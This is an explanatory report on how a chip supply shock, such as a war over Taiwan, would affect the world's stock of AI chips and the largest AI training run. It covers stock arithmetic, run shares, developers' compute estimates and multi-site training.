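# The largest AI training run and the world's stock of AI chips after a chip supply shock

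## What does a chip supply shock take away, and what does it leave?

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, nearly all of the world's supply passes through one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan. A chip supply shock is a sudden loss of a large part of this production, for example through a war over the island, a blockade or an earthquake. This matters to forecasters because developers have improved their models largely by training them with more and more computing power.

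A halt in production would stop new chips from arriving, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. The largest training run at any time uses only a small part of them. A leading developer or a state that could move chips from other uses might therefore keep enlarging its biggest run for a while without new chips. How long depends in part on how many chips exist, how fast they drop out of service and how soon factories recover.

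### Units and terms

A training run is the computation that produces a single AI model, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Its size is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known by this measure, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

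AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists as 1,979 trillion a second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

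No run keeps its chips at their peak rate throughout. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the run achieves, and the size of a run follows from four quantities:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

In an analysis of how long AI investments take to produce results, Epoch AI calculates that running 1,000 H100s for two months at 30 percent utilisation provides roughly 10^24 FLOP, counting each chip at 10^15 operations a second. The total depends on the chips used, whether or not they are newly made. A developer can enlarge a run by using more of the existing chips, or by running them for longer or more efficiently.

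The compute stock is all the AI chips installed in the world at a given time, measured in H100e. Chip supply is the amount of H100e that factories produce in a year. A timeline model is a quantitative model that forecasts when AI will reach a given level of capability, often using computing power as an input.

### The stock with and without new chips

Stock and supply stand in the same relation as the water in a bath and the flow from the tap. If $S_t$ is the stock at the start of a year, $R_t$ the chips that owners retire during the year and $N_t$ the new supply, then

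$$S_{t+1} = S_t - R_t + N_t$$

A complete halt sets $N_t$ to zero and leaves the other terms unchanged. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, roughly triple the stock a year earlier. If we take that as the starting stock and assume it would have tripled again, the world would have had 60 million H100e a year later with normal production. With a complete halt, it would have 20 million, or 18 million if owners retired a tenth of their chips. The table applies the same calculation to longer halts.

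| Length of halt | Stock without the shock | Stock with a halt, nothing retired | Stock with a halt, a tenth retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 million H100e | 20 million | 18 million |
| 20 months | 125 million | 20 million | 17 million |
| 2 years | 180 million | 20 million | 16 million |

Almost all of what the shock takes away is future growth. The size of the loss therefore depends on the growth rate, which makes it much less certain than the size of the remaining stock. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A later estimate by Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, was 2.6-fold. At those rates, a stock of 20 million H100e would grow to 66 million or 52 million in a normal year, while a halt would leave it at 20 million. A halt that began at the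 end of 2026 would start from a larger stock, but the proportions would be the same.

A complete halt is the simplest case and probably too severe. The expected supply in the example is 40 million H100e, so each tenth of it that factories elsewhere delivered would add 4 million to the stock.

Some of the chips that have been sold are not yet working. A chip has to be shipped, installed in a server and powered before it does any work, and sellers may record a sale before the data centre has the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and operation is three months, and about 12 million if it is six months. The operating stock would therefore keep growing for some months after production stopped, by 25% with the shorter lag and by two thirds with the longer one, provided that the chips in transit had already left the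 affected area.

### How long the remaining chips last

The estimate of 20 million is a running total of sales that doesn't subtract chips no longer in use. In the notes to *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the estimate, Epoch AI defends this on the grounds that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. It notes that exact service life is disputed, and in its methodology it considers a typical lifespan of three to six years likely.

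As a rough calculation of what that range means in a halt, suppose that the stock has tripled every year and that every chip dies exactly three years after its sale. When production stops, about 69 percent of the chips are less than a year old, 23 percent are in their second year and 8 percent are in their third. The stock then shrinks by 8 percent in the first year, by 31 percent by the end of the second and to nothing by the end of the third. If chips last six years instead, less than 4 percent of the stock is gone after three years, so service life makes a large difference in a halt of three years or more. The one-tenth in the example above is a slightly pessimistic guess for the first year.

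Even the short end of the range may be misleading, because owners often retire a working chip when a better one comes along. Epoch AI has measured how quickly this happens in the training of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Epoch AI attributes this turnover to newer generations of chips that deliver more computation per dollar and per watt, and in a supply shock those generations do not arrive.

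The owner of an H100 also has little reason to switch it off. Electricity for the chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, and the chip rents for more than $15,000 a year, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 while factories were at full production, and the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel has argued that an H100 is worth more now than three years ago. A supply shock would presumably push prices higher still.

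When a chip breaks down in normal times, its operator can buy a replacement. During a supply halt, the replacement has to come from elsewhere in the existing stock, as do the memory, cables and power equipment that keep a server running. Some of those parts come from the same region as the chips.

War can also destroy chips directly. During the Iran war of 2026, Iranian attacks hit Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf and interrupted Amazon's services there. Most of the world's AI compute would survive a war over Taiwan if the fighting stayed in the western Pacific. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the United States and China began to strike each other's territory, the 18 or 20 million in the example would be too high.

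### Why Taiwan is the standard case

An advanced AI chip needs three things that few firms can supply: a logic die, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging. The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic, and packaging joins it to the memory. The memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC's plants in Taiwan handle nearly all the leading-edge die fabrication and the packaging, so a single event on the island could stop both.

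Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for the Taiwan Strait in February 2026. It estimates that losing Taiwan's output would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 percent. In its war scenario, output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent, because factories elsewhere also lose Taiwanese materials and packaging. This could happen without a direct attack on Taiwan's chip factories. A blockade would cut off their supplies and exports, cyberattacks could disable their power and water, and engineers might stay at home during a siege. Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely for now but thinks the risk is rising.

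The figure of 62 percent also covers processors for phones and laptops, so it is a poor guide to AI chips alone. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. This suggests that after a shock governments could, in principle, switch some of the surviving logic capacity from phone chips to AI chips. The switch would take time because engineers have to adapt a chip's design to each factory's process. Packaging has no comparable reserve, and may well be harder to replace.

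Some production would continue. TSMC has a fab in Arizona and is investing in more fabs there and in Japan and Germany. Intel makes chips in the United States. Huawei, whose chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

### How long recovery might take

Estimates of the recovery time differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s "for perhaps 15 years". Rivals that already run advanced fabs might match TSMC's technology fairly soon but still produce far fewer chips than the world made before. The 15-year estimate assumes that the world has lost the whole Taiwanese industry and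 must replace its factories, tools and engineering skill at the same time.

Peacetime lead times are a rough guide to how quickly fabs could be upgraded or built after a shock. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. The equipment, chiefly from the Dutch firm ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the remaining time is spent installing it and reaching a good yield (the proportion of chips that work). A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years from the decision to invest. Construction alone has taken about two and a half years on average in the United States, and TSMC's Arizona plant was expected to need about three, not including permits.

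Given these numbers, 20 months looks optimistic for anything beyond getting more output from existing plants. A government in wartime might waive permits and pay extra for speed, but it would be competing with every other government for the same ASML machines, and it would lack many of the Taiwanese engineers who know how to get good yields from them. Fifteen years is harder to assess, but there is little need to do so here, because nobody can say what the stock would have been after fifteen years of peace. Even for the next few years, Epoch AI doubts that computing power can keep growing at its recent pace unless AI transforms the economy. The table above therefore stops at two years.

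### A milder test: the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 the chip industry went through a real but less severe supply shock. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The closure held up about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and cut off about a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers and as an inert gas. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. Taiwan and South Korea, which together make most logic chips and much of the memory, get roughly 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from natural gas.

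In April, when a ceasefire had only just been agreed and the strait was still largely shut, Epoch AI expected chip production to continue because the industry's profit margins could absorb much higher power prices. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, some 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that cost around $3 billion, less than 3 percent of the company's revenue. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, and Nvidia's gross margin is 70 to 75 percent. A graphics processor that sells for $40,000 may cost TSMC about $5,000 to make. On these figures, the price of power would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. Epoch AI also thought that if power ran short, Taiwan and South Korea would ration other businesses first.

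The reasoning about helium was similar but less confident. Chipmakers use about 24 percent of the world's supply by one estimate, and experts who spoke to the New York Times thought they could outbid other buyers, though the logistics might be difficult. South Korea said its reserves would last through June.

The forecast proved correct. In July TSMC announced record quarterly results, and AI chips brought in around a third of its revenue, as Morgan reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026). The July figures partly reflect wafers that went into production before any shortage could affect them, so the autumn figures are better evidence. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100e, a tenth of the world's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

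Even so, growth may have slowed a little. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown within that period, but they are weak evidence that the war had an effect, because they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

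The Hormuz case is good evidence that AI chipmakers can get through a shortage of inputs that are still for sale, because they paid more and other buyers went short. A war over Taiwan would shut down the fabs and packaging lines themselves, so no buyer could get their output at any price.

### Two ways to put the shock into a model

Few AI forecasts include a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that forecasters tend to assume AI would provoke such a war, so they leave out one that begins for other reasons. A modeller who wants to include a war has to decide which quantity the lost chips reduce.

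In a global-stock shock, the modeller lowers world compute and assumes the largest training run shrinks in proportion. If the world has 20 million H100e instead of 60 million, the largest run is a third of the size it would otherwise have been.

In a largest-run shock, the modeller changes only the trend of the largest run, and only by the amount that consolidation cannot offset. Consolidation means moving existing chips from other uses or owners to one developer or project. Suppose staying on trend required three times as many chips as the year before. If a developer could gather them all from the existing stock, the largest run would stay on trend that year despite the halt in chip supply. It would fall behind only once the developer could gather no more.

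Epoch AI drew a similar distinction for peacetime in its analysis of lead times. It argued that slow construction most directly limits a laboratory's total stock of compute, and that training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger fraction of that stock. The two ways of modelling a supply shock differ in how they treat the run share, which is the part of the compute stock that the largest run occupies while it lasts. A global-stock shock leaves the run share where it would have been without the halt, while a largest-run shock lets it rise.

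## How small a share of the world's AI compute does the largest training run use?

Consolidation can offset lost chip supply only if most of the world's AI chips are used for something other than the largest training run. A run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 1 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The size of the largest runs since then is less clear, as is how quickly their share is growing.

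### A run the size of Grok 4

Grok 4's training came to about 5×10^26 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. Rearranging the formula for the size of a run gives the number of chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}}$$

Suppose that each H100e has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, that utilisation is 40 percent and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. One chip then performs about 3.1×10^21 operations during the run, so the run needs

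$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{3.1 \times 10^{21}} \approx 160{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, so the run share is 1 percent. Over a full year, at the same utilisation, that stock could perform about 2×10^29 operations. The run would use 0.25 percent of that total because it occupies its chips for a quarter of the year. A developer could make a run four times larger by using the same chips for a whole year, though models trained with better methods might surpass it before it was finished.

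This result depends on the assumed duration and utilisation. A 60-day run at 30 percent utilisation would need 320,000 H100e, or 2 percent of the operating stock. A 180-day run at 50 percent would need 64,000, or 0.4 percent. The result also depends on the number format, because an H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and nearly twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If xAI had done all the arithmetic in 8 bits at the same utilisation, about 80,000 H100e would have been enough.

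The world had fewer chips when xAI trained the model, which it released in July 2025. If the stock tripled at a steady pace during 2025 and chips took three months to install, about 7 million H100e were operating at the end of March and 9 million at the end of June. The same 160,000 H100e would have been around 2 percent of that operating stock.

The size of Colossus 1, then xAI's main data centre, provides a rough check on this number. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 200,000 H100e in February 2025. A 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation would have needed 160,000, so that figure is plausible. A 60-day run at the same utilisation would have needed 240,000, more than the site had. The figure also suggests that xAI gave one model most of the chips at its main site, which a developer with many more chips does not need to do.

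### Has anyone trained a larger model since?

Developers rarely publish how much compute their training runs use, and Epoch AI notes that it has only limited data on the closed models released after early 2025. Grok 4 may therefore still be the largest known run partly because outsiders know so little about later models.

The hardware for much larger runs exists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100e. On the assumptions above, 90 days of training there would use 4.7×10^27 FLOP, about nine times as much as Grok 4. The historical trend also suggests a run of similar size. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing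 at that rate after Grok 4's release, it would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

A disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes that extrapolation look doubtful. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on how the company's models have improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan states that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure covers all of training, according to a clarification on Twitter reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It includes both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows.

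A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100e. That is 0.2 percent of the stock operating at the end of 2025 and less than 3 percent of Anthropic's own chips at that date. One of the leading developers was thus producing frontier models with at most a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, when the trend implied runs several times larger than Grok 4's. The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). A later model could be several times the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still fall below 10^26 FLOP.

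Kaplan's statement is about most models, and the largest run is by definition an exception. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5×10^27 FLOP for a pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, and outsiders have tended to guess too high. After the disclosure, Nesov halved an earlier estimate that the smaller Opus 4 models used about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute.

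The largest run may also belong to another company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published its own record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The evaluation group METR estimates, according to Radar Digital, that this loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Either larger runs or better algorithms could explain the acceleration, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI has trained something far bigger than Grok 4.

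The disclosure weakens the idea that the largest run grows steadily and raises capabilities as it does. Kaplan credits much of Anthropic's progress to better algorithms, and reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model whose pretraining was no better than its predecessor's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A developer that can improve its models this way may start a very large run only when new hardware makes it cheap, and refine its existing models in the meantime. The size of the largest run would then rise in uneven steps. Runs are also harder to count if, as Nesov suspects, Anthropic and OpenAI both continue the pretraining of existing models, because it is then partly a matter of definition whether the new model's total includes the operations used to train the older one.

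The table shows how this uncertainty affects the largest run's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. It uses a total of about 42 million H100e, which is the 16 million operating a year earlier multiplied by Li's estimate of 2.6-fold annual growth.

| Assumed largest run | FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of 42 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 1×10^26 | 32,000 | 0.08% |
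| Nothing larger than Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 160,000 | 0.4% |
| Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run | 1.5×10^27 | 480,000 | 1.1% |
| Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4 | 5×10^27 | 1.6 million | 3.8% |

The last row is probably too high for any finished run, because a run of that size would need slightly more chips than the largest known data centre holds. The largest run so far is at least as large as Grok 4's, though a run of that size need not be under way now. The largest current run's share of the world's AI compute is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten, but it is small throughout that range.

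If the largest training run uses a small share of the world's AI compute, there are more chips left to gather for a larger run after a supply shock. However, if developers keep their runs small because they can improve models by other means, the gathered chips would also add less to capabilities than a forecasting model based on the size of the largest run would predict.

### Between one run and the world's stock

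Figures for "frontier AI" compute can refer to quantities that differ by a factor of forty. A figure of one tenth for OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute includes the chips that serve ChatGPT users and those that run small experiments. The quantities nest as follows, with sizes taken from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Quantity | H100e | Share of the 16 million operating |
|---|---|---|
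| One 90-day run the size of Grok 4's | 160,000 | 1% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | about 900,000 | 6% |
| All the compute OpenAI uses | 1.7 million | 11% |
| The five best-resourced developers together | 6.1 million | 38% |
| The world | 16 million | 100% |

R&D compute is the compute a developer uses for experiments, automated researchers and training, rather than for serving customers. It was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. It was more than half of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, according to the company's stock market filing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

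If OpenAI had carried out a run the size of Grok 4's at the end of 2025, the run share would have been the product of three fractions:

$$\underbrace{18\%}_{\text{run / R\&D compute}} \times \underbrace{52\%}_{\text{R\&D / OpenAI total}} \times \underbrace{11\%}_{\text{OpenAI / world}} \approx 1\%$$

OpenAI could give the run a larger share of its R&D compute by cancelling other research, and give R&D a larger share of its total compute by serving fewer customers. If both shares had been 100 percent, it could have done a training run eleven times the size of Grok 4's on the chips it was already using. A larger run would have required chips that other companies were using.

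#### How Epoch AI arrives at the developers' shares

Epoch AI published its first estimates in May 2026. They put OpenAI at 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20 to 30 percent. With the AI laboratories of Google and Meta added, the total was probably still under half. In September it released a more detailed model, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives these figures for the same date:

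| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates count the compute each developer uses, regardless of who owns it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), they come from a simulation that draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a median and a range.

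The estimate for OpenAI has the best foundation, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into chips using the mix of processors that Nvidia sold over the period and the power that a server needs for each processor. An independent calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to Epoch AI's 1.7 million. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts cover computing equipment alone, which Epoch AI considers 90 percent likely. If they also cover cooling and other overheads, the estimate should be well below 1.7 million.

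The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put its competitor's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That figure fits what Epoch AI knows about an Amazon campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e. It fits less well with spending. Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but the memo implies that it had about three quarters as much power. Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which could help explain the difference.

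The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are closer to educated guesses. Epoch AI knows fairly well how many chips the parent companies own, but much of that compute is used to recommend posts and advertisements or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's operating chips at 46 percent, with a range of 32 to 67 percent. It assumes a share of about half for Meta's laboratory, and describes its range for that estimate as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

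The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the operating stock. If chips take six months to come into service instead of three, the operating stock falls to 12 million and the share rises to about half. That overstates the effect, because a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips to give their laboratories. The stock is uncertain too, since most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting them could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total. Even so, the five developers' share at the end of 2025 was probably under half.

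### How fast the shares are moving

The run share rises when the largest run grows faster than the stock, and the recent growth rates suggest that it has been rising.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Anthropic's total compute | 5.7× | 2025 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
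| World stock | 3×, then 2.6× | 2025, then the latest estimate |
| Chips newly sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

The rate for Anthropic is the least certain, because it compares the estimate based on power with an estimate for 2024 based on spending. The two rates for the stock come from different estimates, so they do not by themselves prove that growth has slowed. But if new supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips always make up most of the stock.

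If the stock tripled during 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the operating total rose from about 11 percent to 18 percent that year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Epoch AI expected in May that each company's computing power would grow about fourfold in 2026, which would give the two companies roughly a quarter of the world's operating compute by the end of the year.

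Epoch AI has worked through what happens if such a difference in growth persists. In its illustration, two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share rises by a third each year, because 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five:

$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^5 \approx 84\%$$

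Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and two years of data are too few to establish a trend. However, the gap in growth was wider in 2025 than in the illustration. Epoch AI also notes that the remaining compute would run out sooner if four or five developers were expanding at this rate.

If the two developers are the same size, everyone else combined has nine times as many chips as either developer at the start, but only one and a half times as many after five years. A developer hit by a supply shock at that point would have much less to gain from other companies' chips, though it would already control far more of the world's compute.

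#### Headroom before a shock

The ceiling share is the highest run share that engineering, money and law would allow. Headroom is the ceiling share divided by the present run share, or how many times its present size the largest run could reach on existing chips. With an illustrative ceiling share of 20 percent and a run share of 1 percent, the headroom is 20.

If the ceiling share stays the same, headroom changes with the ratio of the two growth rates:

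$$\text{headroom after } t \text{ years} = \text{headroom now} \times \left(\frac{\text{growth of the stock}}{\text{growth of the run}}\right)^t$$

If the stock triples each year and the largest run grows fivefold, headroom falls by 40 percent a year, whatever the ceiling. A headroom of 20 falls to 7 after two years and to less than 3 after four. If the stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, headroom falls to 5 after two years and 1.5 after four. The same halt in chip production would therefore disrupt the largest run's growth trend more in 2030 than in 2026, because the run's growth in peacetime would already have used up most of the spare chips.

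This calculation assumes that all growth in training compute comes from using more H100e. But part of the fivefold trend comes from longer training, which makes a run larger without raising its run share, so headroom probably shrinks somewhat more slowly than the formula implies. Headroom could even have grown recently. If no run had exceeded Grok 4's by the end of 2026, the run share would have dropped to 0.4 percent and headroom would have risen from 20 to about 50. Kaplan's disclosure makes slow growth in the largest run more plausible, which is a reason to treat the 40 percent a year as a fast case.

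In peacetime, the largest run cannot grow faster than the stock forever. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the stock does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from a level that may be around $1 trillion in 2027. A developer whose largest run had also reached its maximum share would have no spare chips to add to it. A halt in chip supply would then immediately stop the run's growth, so the forecast would be almost the same whether the shock was applied to the global stock or to the largest run.

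## Can scattered chips be joined into one larger training run?

A training run that used a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would use about 4.2 million H100e. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, holds 1.5 million. To make a run much larger than today's, a developer would have to train one model at several sites at once.

The table shows how many sites that would take. As before, it assumes a world stock of 42 million H100e, a 90-day run and 40 percent utilisation.

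| Run share | H100e needed | Size of the run, FLOP | Sites as large as Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420,000 | 1.3×10^27 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 2.1 million | 6.5×10^27 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 4.2 million | 1.3×10^28 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 8.4 million | 2.6×10^28 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 21 million | 6.5×10^28 | 14 |

The last column is optimistic because few sites are nearly as large as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the largest sites at the time at about 300,000 H100e. Holding 20 percent of the stock would take 28 sites of that size.

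Single sites have not grown much faster than the stock of chips either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues, the leading system of June 2030 will have two million chips and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint and think companies may split their runs between locations as a result. Developers therefore have a reason to learn multi-site training even without a supply shock.

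### How developers split a run

Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the model processes a large batch of data. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism:

1. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and receives its own part of the batch.
2. Each group processes its data and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter (the model's internal numbers).
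3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same update, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips within a group also divide the model. Some hold different layers, and some split the calculations within a layer. They exchange intermediate results many times in each training step, so most of them have to be close together. The gradients in step 3 are much easier to send over a distance, because the groups need to exchange them only once per training step.

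How long the exchange takes depends mainly on bandwidth. Take a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, and a link between two sites that carries 10 terabits a second. Sending the gradients across once takes

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 8 \text{ bits per byte}}{10^{13} \text{ bits per second}} = 1.6 \text{ seconds}$$

If the chips calculate for five seconds in each step and then wait for the transfer, the run takes about a third longer. Each transfer would take 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection, which is typical of a business internet line. But if the sites exchange updates only every 100 steps, the 10-terabit link is busy for 1.6 seconds in every 500. Average traffic falls a hundredfold, from about 3.2 terabits a second to 32 gigabits.

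Distance alone adds little delay when the exchanges are rare. A signal in optical fibre travels 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 3.7 million Nvidia processors at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, far more than any whose size is public, and each training step takes 4.8 seconds. With links of 6,000 terabits a second, the sites could exchange gradients in 0.22 seconds, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. A model with one trillion parameters would need only about 83 terabits a second to exchange gradients in a similar time.

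Adding chips without enlarging the model or the batch shortens each training step, so the exchange takes up a larger share of the time. A developer can lengthen the steps by enlarging the batch, but beyond a certain size the extra data improves the model very little. Epoch AI puts this limit at roughly 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments) for its hypothetical run. With ten times as many chips and the same model and batch, each step would take half a second, and a 0.22-second exchange would add 44% to that. A developer with that many more chips would normally train a larger model on more data, which makes the steps longer again.

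### What developers have done across several sites

Google has combined chips from separate clusters in one training run since its first Gemini model. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that the company trained that model across multiple sites and multiple clusters within them, according to *Multicluster training*, a collection of public statements. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data centre buildings, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

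Meta has published the most detail on joining scattered chips. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several buildings. The links between buildings had between an eighth and a third of the bandwidth available inside each building, but only 11 percent of the traffic had to cross them, and processor utilization stayed high. Meta wants to train on millions of processors in regions more than 200 kilometres apart.

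To prepare for this, Li and colleagues built a test network with spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. They found that the best way to divide a model depends on its design. When they cut the bandwidth between clusters to a sixteenth, a conventional model trained 28 percent faster if the clusters exchanged gradients than if each cluster held different layers. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, giving each cluster different layers was up to 49 percent faster. In one simulation with 62 exchanges per step, a delay equivalent to about 200 kilometres of fibre slowed training sharply. A developer that joined new sites in a hurry could therefore lose much of the benefit until its engineers adapted the training software to the new network.

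There is less evidence for training over longer distances. In an Nvidia test, training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart kept more than 96 percent of its normal speed, according to AIgazine's *Decentralized AI training*. Microsoft has joined its data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the network can combine different generations of supercomputers and that the company added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, says the network can carry up to 400 terabits a second. If one pair of sites could use all of that capacity, they could send the gradients of a model with 10^12 parameters in 0.04 seconds.

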